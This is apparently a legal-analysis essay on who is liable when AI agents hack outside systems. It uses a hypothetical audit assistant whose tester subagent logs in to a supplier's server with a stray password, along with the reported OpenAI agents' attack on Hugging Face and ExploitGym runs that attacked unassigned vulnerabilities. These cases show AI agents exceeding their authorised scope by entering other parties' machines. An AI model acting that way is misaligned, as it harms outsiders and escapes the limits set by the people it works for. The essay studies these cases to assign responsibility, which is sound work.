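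Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asks why OpenAI isn't facing CFAA charges for what its agents did in July, and how the case differs from the Morris worm, which was also an experiment that escaped. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine by guessing passwords and exploiting flaws. To avoid overloading the machines, he had it check whether a copy was already running. In case an administrator faked the answer, he also had it install another copy one time in seven even if the answer was yes. That ratio was a kind of cap on spawning, and he set it far too high. A jury convicted him, and in 1991 an appeals court upheld the verdict, holding that the government had to prove he intended the unauthorised access but not the damage.

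That ruling answers much of Schneier's question. Morris wrote his program to get into other people's computers, and only the scale surprised him, whereas OpenAI had tried to contain its agents. Of the three audit firms, only the one that wanted access resembles Morris.

Section 1030(a)(5)(B) of the CFAA covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and, as a result, recklessly causes damage. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), a law firm's alert, suggests that a company could face exposure under this provision if it deliberately disables safety guardrails while leaving a connection to outside networks. But the recklessness standard applies only to the damage. Prosecutors must still prove intentional access without authorisation, so the original difficulty remains. The audit adds a further problem, since the statute defines damage as impairing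 data or systems, and listing directories impairs neither.

The supplier could instead sue under the CFAA if its losses reached $5,000, and investigating a break-in could easily cost that much. However, the section that allows such suits expressly excludes claims for the negligent design of software. If the supplier's real complaint is that the firm left out a rule about outside machines, it would have to frame the claim differently or sue under another law. These questions may soon reach a court. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* at the end of September that OpenAI was being sued over its agents' attacks and that Anthropic regarded liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question.

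### Knowledge after the first incident

Officials and former prosecutors have given different answers since July. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026), FBI director Kash Patel suggested to Congress that the bureau would go after people who create models for the purpose of committing crimes, which he presented as a matter of resources. In the audit example, the bureau would then pursue only the firm that wanted access. Attorney General Todd Blanche said only that the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who violates criminal law. Michael Zweiback, who used to run a cybercrime section in Los Angeles, thinks the department has statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, thinks it would be "a pretty big stretch" to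 call the companies' conduct intentional.

Leonard Bailey, who once led the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not turn to a CFAA charge under the current statute. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that the law might still apply to the companies because of what they now know. In his view, the first company could plead ignorance, but nobody can after a second, third or fourth incident. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) likewise writes that the central issue is now when an agent will go rogue and hack someone, not whether one will.

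Kajunju's argument is strongest against a company that repeats the same sort of test with the same sort of model. It is weaker against the audit firm, whose assistant has a different job and different tools. The argument also establishes only general knowledge that agents sometimes break in, much as a builder of tower blocks knows that construction sometimes causes deaths. The Justice Department's standard concerns knowledge of the facts of a particular access.

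Some of OpenAI's knowledge was more specific. In *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, seldo points to the ExploitGym research paper, which OpenAI staff co-wrote and which came out two months before the attack. In its tests, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, the hidden strings that prove an attack worked, but 90 of them didn't count because the model had used a different vulnerability from the assigned one. This is good evidence that OpenAI could have expected agents to use methods other than the one assigned, but weaker evidence that it could have expected them to attack another company, which is a much bigger departure than finding a second flaw in a test machine.

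A bill introduced around the start of October would make this kind of knowledge matter more legally. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that one of the bill's two parts would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they failed to add reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. The firm that never considered break-ins could then be liable, since it had reason to know what a capable model can do with a shell.

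The other part covers operators who knowingly run an agent that "recklessly causes" hacking damage or loss. If that wording reflects the bill, a court would have to decide either that an agent can be reckless, meaning aware of a risk and disregarding it, or that the operator is the one who must be reckless.

### Whose access it was

A court has to decide who accessed a computer before asking whether the access was intentional. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided that question for an AI agent in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Amazon had sued to stop Perplexity's browser assistant from shopping on Amazon for its users. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), Perplexity argued that none of its own computers had ever accessed Amazon's servers, and that any intent to enter password-protected pages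 belonged to the user who gave the order.

The court agreed that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon. It did not treat the assistant itself as the one accessing the site because, however advanced, the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges said they were deciding only what "access" means in the CFAA, on the facts before them, and not whether Perplexity might be liable in tort.

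A shopper who tells an assistant to buy a kettle has asked for the access needed to buy it. The audit's user asked for a check of a supplier's exposure but never asked for a login, so treating that user as the person who accessed the server would mean that nobody intended the access. The result might also depend on where the tester's shell ran. If it ran on the firm's servers, the firm couldn't argue, as Perplexity did, that the access didn't come from its own computers.

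The legal scholar Eric Goldman, who published McCarthy's post on his blog with his own comments, expects courts to look more closely at what providers do to help their users. He thinks a provider will at some undefined point become the party that legally acts. The later stages of the case fit that expectation. In November, Eslinger (2026) reported in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* that the trial judge thought a claim about tinkering by Perplexity's own employees might be viable. On 1 December, the judge trimmed Amazon's amended suit but let its claims about iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

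### Acting through someone who lacks guilt

Under the criminal law doctrine of innocent agency, someone who uses an innocent person, such as a child or a deceived messenger, to commit a crime is guilty as if they had committed it themselves. US federal law has a similar rule for anyone who "willfully causes" an act that would be an offence if they performed it directly.

An English case from 1840 closely resembles spawning. Catherine Michael wanted to kill her baby, so she gave the child's nurse a bottle of poison and said it was medicine. The nurse decided that the baby didn't need it and left the bottle on a mantelpiece. Days later, the nurse's five-year-old son gave some to the baby, who died. The judges upheld Michael's conviction for murder, although the poison had reached the baby through someone she had never involved.

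The firm that wanted access is in much the same position. It didn't choose the worker or write the delegation message, but neither fact helps it. It also matters little whether the model is an innocent agent or, as the Ninth Circuit put it, a tool, because either way the firm used the model to gain access.

The doctrine doesn't apply to the other two firms, because it requires a guilty person behind the innocent one. The law of aiding and abetting doesn't apply to them either, because it requires someone else to have committed the offence. The tester isn't a person under the statute, the user made an ambiguous request, and the trainer knew nothing about the audit. Each part of the offence happened, but no person both committed the act and had the intention. According to the summary of Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, "Hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in."

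Many harms have no intending party, and people don't usually regard that as a fault in the law. Arson law, for example, doesn't cover a fire that starts in old wiring. The login is harder to accept as an accident because it looks purposeful. According to an article in Just Security, the unpredictability of generative AI arguably shields developers from offences that require knowledge, while its many legitimate uses make it difficult to show that they intended an unlawful one.

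### Suppliers of general-purpose means

Legitimate uses also protected the defendant in *Cox v. Sony*, which the US Supreme Court decided unanimously on 25 March 2026. Music companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, over subscribers who infringed copyright. According to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*, the Court held that a provider is liable for contributing to infringement only if it intended its service for that use, and that knowing some subscribers infringe is not enough. A copyright owner can prove intent by showing either that the provider induced the infringement or that it sold a service tailored to it.

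A vendor of spawning tools resembles Cox. Anthropic and OpenAI supply a way to divide work that suits both a code audit and a break-in, and they know that some users will misuse it. But *Cox* concerns copyright, and AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026) notes that Justice Sotomayor's concurrence would have left room for other forms of secondary liability. Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability* says the decision may have implications for generative AI services, but that is not a ruling about agents. Cox also carried its subscribers' traffic without choosing any of it, whereas a spawning tool comes with a model that decides what the workers do, and that model may be the vendor's own.

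The table applies these rules to the three firms. The last row supposes that a court extended the reasoning in *Cox* to hacking.

| Rule | Firm that wanted access | Firm that knew it was likely | Firm that never considered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: intended purpose | Depends on its documents | Depends on its documents | Depends on its documents |
| EU: reasonably foreseeable misuse | Depends on what was foreseeable | Same, and its trials are evidence | Same; ignorance doesn't help |
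| US: intentional access | Probably met | Probably not met | Not met |
| US: reckless damage after intentional access | Fails, since nothing was impaired | Fails on access too | Fails on access too |
| Acting through an innocent agent | Met | Not met | Not met |
| *Cox* | Met only if it encouraged break-ins or tailored the tester to them | Not met | Not met |

Under *Cox*, even the firm that wanted access might escape if it kept its wish to itself and sold an ordinary auditing tool.

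### Whether a model can intend

Stockopedia reported that a judge at the Ninth Circuit's hearing in the Perplexity case asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" The court didn't have to answer. If the answer were yes, the break-in in the audit example would have a party that intended it after all.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention in a way that could apply to software. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if the outcome is part of its reason for acting, so that if the outcome were guaranteed anyway, the agent would have no reason to prefer that action to some alternative. The definition doesn't require consciousness, and an experimenter can test whether an agent meets it. An investigator could rerun the audit and tell the tester beforehand that the old password still works. If the tester then didn't log in, it had presumably logged in the first time to find out whether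 the password worked, and the access was its chosen means. The login would also have left an entry in the supplier's logs, but guaranteeing that entry would presumably not change what the tester did, so the entry would count as a side effect.

Above the Law reaches a similar conclusion about the July attack with a less technical argument. The models were deliberately trying to get into Hugging Face's systems, and on this view only that intent matters under the statute.

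The offence requires the tester to have known that the access was unauthorised, as well as to have tried to get in. Its delegation message told it to find out what the server exposed, and it had a password from the client's own files, so it may have assumed that the supplier consented. The orchestrator had read the user's request but didn't know about the password. Even if both instances were capable of a guilty state of mind, neither clearly had all of the one required. In the Hugging Face attack, intention is easier to ascribe because the agents' reasoning showed that they knew the attack was outside their tasks.

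A bigger difficulty is that a court can't imprison a model, so the model's intention would be useful mainly if the law attributed it to a company. US law has done this with employees since a 1909 Supreme Court decision. A company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. At a Senate hearing, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm also compared AI agents to employees. He said the reports on the July attack would read like an indictment that includes a confession if someone replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee".

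The replacement assumes that an agent's intention can be attributed to the company that runs it, which a prosecutor would have to establish and which Raj expects to be hard. Companies answer for their employees under rules that courts developed with human beings in mind, and the law can punish those employees separately. The rules could change to cover agents, but then the audit firm that never considered break-ins would be guilty of a deliberate one, because its software had an aim that nobody at the firm shared. That seems too harsh for a failure of attention, and a legislature that wants to hold the firm liable could drop the requirement of intent instead.

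### Whether tight caps help or hurt a developer

The limits a developer sets are evidence of care, but they also show that the developer thought about what could go wrong. Lawyers sometimes worry about this, and the worry is reasonable under a rule based on recklessness, because awareness of the risk is half of what the other side has to prove.

A cap's value as evidence depends on which risk it addresses. A limit of six workers is poor evidence that anyone foresaw a break-in or tried to prevent one. A rule that confines the tester to the client's machines is strong evidence of both. Suppose the firm that saw 30 logins in 100 trials had added such a rule, but it failed because its script lacked permission to run. The file would prove that the firm knew about the risk, but it would also make it hard to say that the firm had disregarded it, unless nobody had checked that the rule worked. If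 the firm had instead responded to the trials by lowering the number of workers from ten to six, it would have proved that it knew about the risk while doing almost nothing to prevent the logins.

Removing a restriction looks worse than never having set one. A firm that restricts the shell, then lifts the restriction after complaints that audits are slow, has shown that it saw the danger and accepted it. This resembles the disabled guardrails that Cohen and colleagues discuss. Adding a restriction after an incident is safer. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, US courts don't admit such later precautions as proof of earlier culpable conduct, though the new restriction could still help show what the firm knew if a similar incident followed.

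The firm that never considered break-ins has the best defence under every rule that requires an actual state of mind. This gives firms a bad incentive to skip trials against a dummy server, since trials can only add to what they know. Courts limit the advantage through the doctrine of wilful blindness. In a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court held that people count as knowing a fact if they believe there is a high probability that it exists and deliberately avoid confirming it. The doctrine could cover a firm that skips trials because it suspects what they would show, but it would not cover a firm that never thought of running them.

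Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared the companies to someone who owns a tiger and leaves the cage unlocked. The comparison also suggests why developers should grow less afraid that adding a safeguard will create evidence against them. Locking the cage does little to prove that the owner knew tigers are dangerous, because everybody knows that. As reports of agents breaking into other companies accumulate, a cap on what workers can reach reveals less about what its developer foresaw, but it is still equally good evidence that the developer took care.

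## Rules that assign responsibility without intent

The supplier in the audit example has to investigate a break-in and change its passwords whether the firm behind the assistant wanted the access, knew it was likely or never considered it. Rules that depend on intent treat these three cases very differently. Much of civil law doesn't depend on intent, and some legal scholars think a court could use it to decide who pays for the break-in without first deciding who designed the workers.

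### Objective standards for agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, worry that a company might escape liability by using software where it would once have used a person. If a rule requires an intention and current AI programs have none, the rule may not apply to anyone. They point out that the law already deals with corporations, which have no single human mind, and with people whose thoughts nobody can read. It can ascribe an intention, as when it treats someone who was substantially certain of causing an injury as having intended it, or it can ignore intentions and hold people to the standard of a reasonable person.

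They would use both methods for AI. Courts would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a human being is liable only for acting with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, the people who design, maintain and deploy a program would be liable for failing to take reasonable care.

An employer is liable for what employees do at work, and Ayres and Balkin would not let anyone lower their duty of care by replacing an employee with software. If the audit firm would be liable for a human tester who logged in to the supplier's server, it would be liable for a software tester that did the same. On their account, people can also be liable for careless training, supervision or design, or for hosting a program that a reasonable person would know may cause harm.

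Their main example is a language model that invents a list of crimes and attributes them to a real person. They compare the model to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist, and they would base each company's duty on its part in producing the model. If the prompt came from another AI agent, they would apply the same approach to that agent. A court that applied this approach to delegation messages would ask whether the people who built and deployed the orchestrator took reasonable care over the orders it was likely to give, rather than treat the orchestrator as a manager who gave a bad order.

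Ayres and Balkin also explain why the law sometimes requires a guilty mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors in a case about online threats must show that the defendant had some awareness of how threatening the messages were. Without this requirement, people might censor their own lawful speech for fear of being wrongly convicted. A program has no freedom of speech to protect, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to extend the requirement to the use of programs.

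### Objections to the objective standard

This argument from liberty has a gap, because the defendant is a person rather than the program. Ayres and Balkin themselves insist that people are always the real parties, and people can go to prison or give up useful work for fear of it. If a lack of reasonable care replaced intent in hacking law, a manager could become a criminal through an oversight. Their proposal is much easier to accept for damages than for punishment, and the two applications they work through, defamation and copyright, mostly involve damages.

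In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose keeping the question of intent and answering it separately for each legal purpose. They suggest factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional, and cite experiments in which agents persisted with goals and developed strategies. According to the law firm Jones Walker, they separate attribution from legal personhood, so a developer, deployer or user could be held responsible for the conduct without anyone declaring the system a legal person.

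The two approaches could lead to different conclusions about the login. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen that the tester would use a stray password, Ayres and Balkin's presumption wouldn't apply, since it covers only foreseeable consequences. Under a test based on the tester's conduct, the login might still count as intentional, because the tester found a password, tried it and got in. Whether the firm should then pay is a separate question, and making it pay would be harsh if it had taken every sensible precaution.

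An objective standard also depends on what reasonable developers do, and practice in this area is new. Anthropic changed Claude Code's default nesting depth for agents three times in the summer of 2026, so a court could hardly say that three layers was the reasonable number that July. It could more easily judge a tester that can reach other companies' machines, because the rule against entering them without permission is much older than the software.

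### California's bar on blaming the AI

In California, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not plead that the AI caused the harm autonomously. AB 316 established this rule, which has been in force since 1 January 2026 as *Civil Code section 1714.46*.

The bill had little opposition, and the Assembly accepted the Senate's amendments by 78 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for the state senate, found no defendant who had succeeded with such a defence, so the bill had little to correct. The analysis cites a Canadian case in which Air Canada attempted one. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own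 actions. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared courts would read the bill to exclude any evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final text therefore lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

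The rule may be narrower than it looks. The audit firm can't escape liability by arguing that the model composed the workers. But it can still argue that no reasonable firm would have foreseen this composition, using much the same evidence: the ambiguous request, the model's reading of it and the tester's choice to try the password. The firm now has to use that unpredictability to show that it took reasonable care or that the harm was too remote. Each published case of an agent breaking into something makes that harder to show.

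AB 316 also doesn't make anybody liable, so the supplier must still prove a claim under some other rule. The trainer, vendor, firm and user all developed, modified or used the system. If the supplier sued all four, none could defend itself by blaming the model, though each could still blame the other three.

### Product liability and continuing control

Under the European Union's revised product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a manufacturer is liable for damage from a defective product even if it was careful. The law applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and member states' deadline for adopting national rules was 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

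The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, including software that runs on the supplier's servers. Its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, add that a provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, the effect of other products likely to be used with it, and any ability to learn or acquire new features after sale. A maker therefore can't defend itself by saying that the assistant was harmless until it composed a worker. A court would ask whether people were entitled to expect an assistant that composes its own workers to keep them from doing this sort of damage.

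Manufacturers can usually avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they sold the product. They lose that defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update that was still within their control, and a manufacturer that can supply updates keeps control. This matters for a business that never changes Claude Code's settings while updates change the permitted depth. The changes of summer 2026 came too early for the directive to apply. But if a similar update made a product defective after it had gone on sale under the new rules, Anthropic couldn't use that defence, whether or not anyone at the business knew what a subagent was.

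A manufacturer also controls another party's component if it authorises or consents to the component's integration. But the recitals exclude a manufacturer that merely makes integration technically possible, recommends certain brands or fails to prohibit a component. Of the rules here, this one comes closest to addressing whether permitting something amounts to building it. A vendor doesn't become responsible for every worker type that a plugin's author writes just by letting people install the plugin, but it probably does if it presents the plugin as part of its product. The exclusion is less helpful for a worker that the model creates from the product's own parts, because no outsider has added anything.

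Several companies may be liable for the same defect, and the injured person can recover full damages from any one of them. A component's manufacturer is not liable if the defect is due to the design of the larger product or to instructions from that product's manufacturer. A company that supplied the model could use this defence against the audit firm by arguing that the model was sound and the unrestricted shell was the defect.

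The supplier can't claim under the directive, because only natural persons can, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't used solely for professional purposes, or the loss of data not used for professional purposes. The recitals exclude claims for pure economic loss or privacy infringements alone. If the tester had deleted family photographs that the supplier stored for its customers, those customers might have had a claim, unless someone could restore the files at no cost. The supplier would have to rely on national law, which the directive leaves in place.

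Claimants who do qualify get help proving a defect. If a manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence as a court requires, the court presumes the product is defective. The court may also have to presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely. A firm that kept a full record of its delegation messages could use it to rebut either presumption.

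### Contracts that software makes

Contract law dealt with automated acts well before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted since 1999, lets electronic agents form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed their actions. Trellis, a legal research site, reproduces Ohio's version.

UNCITRAL (2024), the United Nations commission on international trade law, offers a more detailed rule in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that countries can enact. The parties to a contract can agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and that person can't disown it merely because the outcome was unexpected.

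An optional article softens this rule. Suppose the audit's library researcher needs ten licences for a vulnerability database but orders 10,000. The seller can't rely on the order if the buyer couldn't reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the buyer didn't expect it. If the seller had no reason to be suspicious, it can hold the buyer to the order.

UNCITRAL explains in its guide to the model law that it avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision" because they might imply that such systems have a will of their own. For a contract, then, it doesn't matter whether the firm or the model designed the worker that placed the order. But the rule leaves open who "uses" the assistant, the firm that runs it or the person who asked for the audit. Businesses can settle that in advance with clauses like those in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting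 in Business Transactions*, a May 2026 working draft by Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner.

The rule also stops at contracts. The tester and the supplier made no agreement, so neither law attributes the login to anyone.

### Subagents in agency law

Lawyers used the word "subagent" long before software companies did. Under section 3.15 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of US law that the American Law Institute published in 2006, an agent may appoint a subagent only with authority from the principal, the person for whom the agent acts. The agent is then responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. If a homeowner lets an estate agent hire a local firm to show the house, and the firm leaves the door unlocked, the estate agent is responsible to the homeowner.

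The first half of the rule fits spawning quite well. A spawning permission resembles authority to appoint, and a depth of 1 resembles an instruction that appointees may not appoint others. The second half puts responsibility on the appointing agent, which here is the orchestrator, but an orchestrator has no money and can't be sued. The Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, so the orchestrator isn't legally an agent.

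In a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan sees a broader difference between AI agents and the nonhuman persons the law has long recognised, such as corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. Those persons acted through human officeholders whom a court could find, question and replace. AI agents act without legal status, and sometimes no identifiable human fills that role. Making the orchestrator a legal person wouldn't solve the problem, because it would still need a human officeholder and money.

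If the audit firm were in the orchestrator's place, it would answer to the user for the tester's conduct. That seems fair if the user paid for an audit and got a legal dispute. But section 3.15 governs what an agent owes its principal, and the supplier is an outsider. The supplier's claim against the firm would need a different rule, such as an employer's liability for its employees.

The audit's workers run on the firm's account with tools the firm supplied, so they look more like a shop's cashiers than like subagents in the legal sense, whatever the software feature is called. A shop manager who hires a cashier isn't usually responsible for the cashier's mistakes in the way a contractor is for a subcontractor's, because the manager and the cashier both work for the shop. On that view, responsibility would go to the firm rather than the orchestrator.

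Agency law also lets a principal ratify an unauthorised act by later accepting it with knowledge of the material facts. If the user read that the tester had logged in with an old password and then used the directory listing to negotiate with the supplier, that would look like ratification, and the user could become liable for the login. Warning the supplier and deleting the listing would suggest that the user rejected the login. A user who received only the line about outdated credentials might not know enough to ratify anything.

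### Vendors' terms of service

Companies also assign responsibility by contract, often in documents that developers accept without reading. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, compared 14 such documents from nine providers of AI coding tools, as they stood in February 2026. He found that they treat an agent's behaviour as an extension of the user's intent. Users generally own the output and are responsible for it, however much the agent did unprompted. Under Anthropic's consumer terms, for instance, the user bears the risk of "Actions" such as manipulating software.

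This is the opposite of the argument that the model composes the agent. A contract term decides who bears the loss, so it needn't describe accurately who chose what. Treude thinks the term made sense when a person approved each suggestion but becomes less adequate as agents carry out many steps unsupervised. He suggests dividing responsibility among those who start an action, approve a plan, carry it out and deploy the result.

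The documents differ in how much of the loss they shift. Replit and Cursor require users to cover certain losses or claims that arise from their use of the service. Anthropic's consumer terms limit its total liability to the amount the user paid or $100, whichever is greater. OpenAI protects business customers against some claims over output, but not if they disabled or ignored relevant safety features, and not for beta services. Its spawning feature for developers was still in beta in late November 2026, so a developer who used it then had no such protection unless the terms had changed by that time.

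The supplier never accepted any of these terms, so they don't limit what it can claim, but they can affect who ultimately bears the loss. If the supplier won $40,000 from a vendor, an indemnity could make the audit firm reimburse the vendor. If the supplier won the money from the firm instead, a cap like Anthropic's could prevent the firm from recovering more from the vendor than it had paid for the service. Under the EU directive, a contract can't reduce what an injured person may claim, but it can affect how companies divide the loss among themselves.

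### Liability stops in delegation chains

A longer chain of workers makes it harder to find anyone who accepted the risk. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a February 2026 paper from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero propose that liability follow the chain of contracts. If A delegates to B and B delegates to C, then A can hold B responsible for C's failure, and B can turn to C. They doubt that a user can reasonably audit a worker several layers down, so they add what they call liability firebreaks, points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens below it or stop and ask the human principal for new authority.

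Only a person or company can choose the first option, since an orchestrator's promise to pay is worthless. That person or company would have to accept the liability in advance, perhaps with insurance. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest that an agent deposit a financial stake before starting work. The stake protects whoever assigned the task, so it wouldn't help an outsider like the supplier unless someone changed the terms.

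If nobody has agreed to insure the chain, the agent has to stop. In the audit, the orchestrator could have asked whether the supplier had agreed before sending the tester to the supplier's server. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter stops for actions that can't be undone, and entering another company's machine is one of them. But the tester found the password only after it had started, and Claude Code's workers can't ask the user questions, so a tester that stopped would have to report to the orchestrator and rely on it to ask.

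Frequent stops would bring back the problem of people approving things they haven't read. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this and would reserve interruptions for uncertain or critical cases. They also warn against adding someone to the chain who has no real control and is there only to absorb liability. A user who gets a prompt reading "continue with security checks?" would be in that position.

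### Declared callers

Some engineers want programs to state in advance which agent may call which. *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* (Lo, Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, 2026) describes Touba, a programming language in which an agent can delegate to a specialist agent only if the caller lists that specialist among those it can use and the specialist declares that it accepts that caller. If either declaration is missing, the software refuses the call before anything runs. The specialist keeps its own list of tools and gains none from the caller.

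The experiment covered seven business tasks, seven models and five ways of connecting the models to their tools, with each combination repeated five times, for 1,225 runs. With Touba's own interface, six of the models completed all 35 of their runs and the seventh completed 30. The differences between Touba's interface and the other methods were small enough to be due to chance. This suggests that declared permissions needn't stop agents from finishing ordinary work, at least on these tasks.

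The declarations would not have prevented the login. The firm wanted the orchestrator to call the tester and the tester to use a shell, so both calls would have been allowed. Lo and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees cover neither what an authorised tool does internally nor concurrent delegation, which is the usual reason for starting several workers. The declarations are contracts in the programming sense and are not legally binding. Their legal value would be as evidence, because they record who could call the tester and who allowed it.

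### Who pays the supplier

The table applies these rules to the firm that never considered break-ins, which had the best defence under the rules on intent.

| Rule | Who pays the supplier for the login | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care | The firm, if a careful firm would have confined the tester; perhaps the user, vendor or trainer for their own carelessness | The loss is purely financial |
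| Employer's liability, as Ayres and Balkin would extend it | The firm | Courts haven't generally treated software as an employee |
| AB 316 | Whoever is liable under another rule | It creates no liability itself |
| EU product liability | Nobody | The supplier is a company |
| Automated contracting laws | Nobody | The login wasn't a contract |
| Subagency, by analogy | Nobody directly; the firm might answer to the user | The supplier isn't the principal |
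| Terms of service | Nobody directly; the firm or user may have to reimburse a vendor | The supplier isn't a party |
| Liability stop | Whoever agreed to insure the chain | Without an insurer, the tester should have stopped |
| Declared callers | Nobody | The firm permitted the call |

The difficulty in the first row is serious because many US courts refuse compensation for negligence when the loss is only financial and the parties had no special relationship. The supplier spent money on investigators, but the tester didn't damage anything. The supplier would have a better claim if the tester had crashed the server. As things stand, it may still not be compensated even if the law doesn't require intent.

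### Whether the design was defective

Even where liability doesn't depend on intent, a court may have to decide whether somebody designed the system badly. Ayres and Balkin favour the test US courts often use for product designs, which compares a product's risks with its benefits. The claimant usually has to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the harm.

For the audit assistant, the alternative could be a rule confining the tester's commands to the client's machines. A rough way to judge it, which the US judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, is to compare the cost of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Suppose the rule costs $2,000 to add and each login costs an outsider $40,000. For the firm that saw 30 logins in 100 trials, the expected harm is

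0.3 × $40,000 = $12,000 per audit

which makes leaving out the rule plainly unreasonable. The firm that never considered break-ins can't use its ignorance to set the probability at zero. If a reasonable firm would have estimated 1%, the expected harm is $400 per audit, and after five audits it has reached the cost of the rule.

A different alternative design would implicate a different company. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue for designing agents to obey human laws. If a trainer could cheaply have taught its model not to use stray passwords on other people's servers, the supplier could call the model defective. That claim would be stronger if competing models already refused. The vendor could have disabled its workers' access to outside machines by default and let developers turn it on.

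So the court needs to know who could have made the safer choice and how burdensome that choice would have been, but it doesn't need to identify one designer of the whole composition. Rerunning the audit with a restricted shell, a different model or a rewritten delegation message would help answer this narrower authorship question.

### Dividing the loss

Suppose a California court allows a supplier's claim even though the loss is financial, and finds several parties at fault. It might assign 60% to the firm for the unrestricted shell, 20% to the user for leaving a password in the repository, 10% to the vendor for its default settings, and 10% to the supplier for still accepting outdated credentials. If the supplier lost $40,000, it could recover $36,000.

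California holds defendants jointly liable for economic losses, so the supplier could collect its full loss from the firm. The firm could then seek $8,000 from the user and $4,000 from the vendor. If the vendor's terms made the firm cover such claims, the firm would bear $28,000 instead of $24,000.

Sun's accountability weights couldn't supply these percentages because they divide responsibility only among agents, and AB 316 prevents the firm from avoiding damages by blaming an agent. If a jury thinks the worst mistake was the orchestrator's decision to point the tester at the supplier's server, it has to assign that mistake to a company or person instead. It could choose the company that trained the model to settle ambiguities without asking, the firm that never told the model to stay off other people's machines, or the user whose request allowed both readings.
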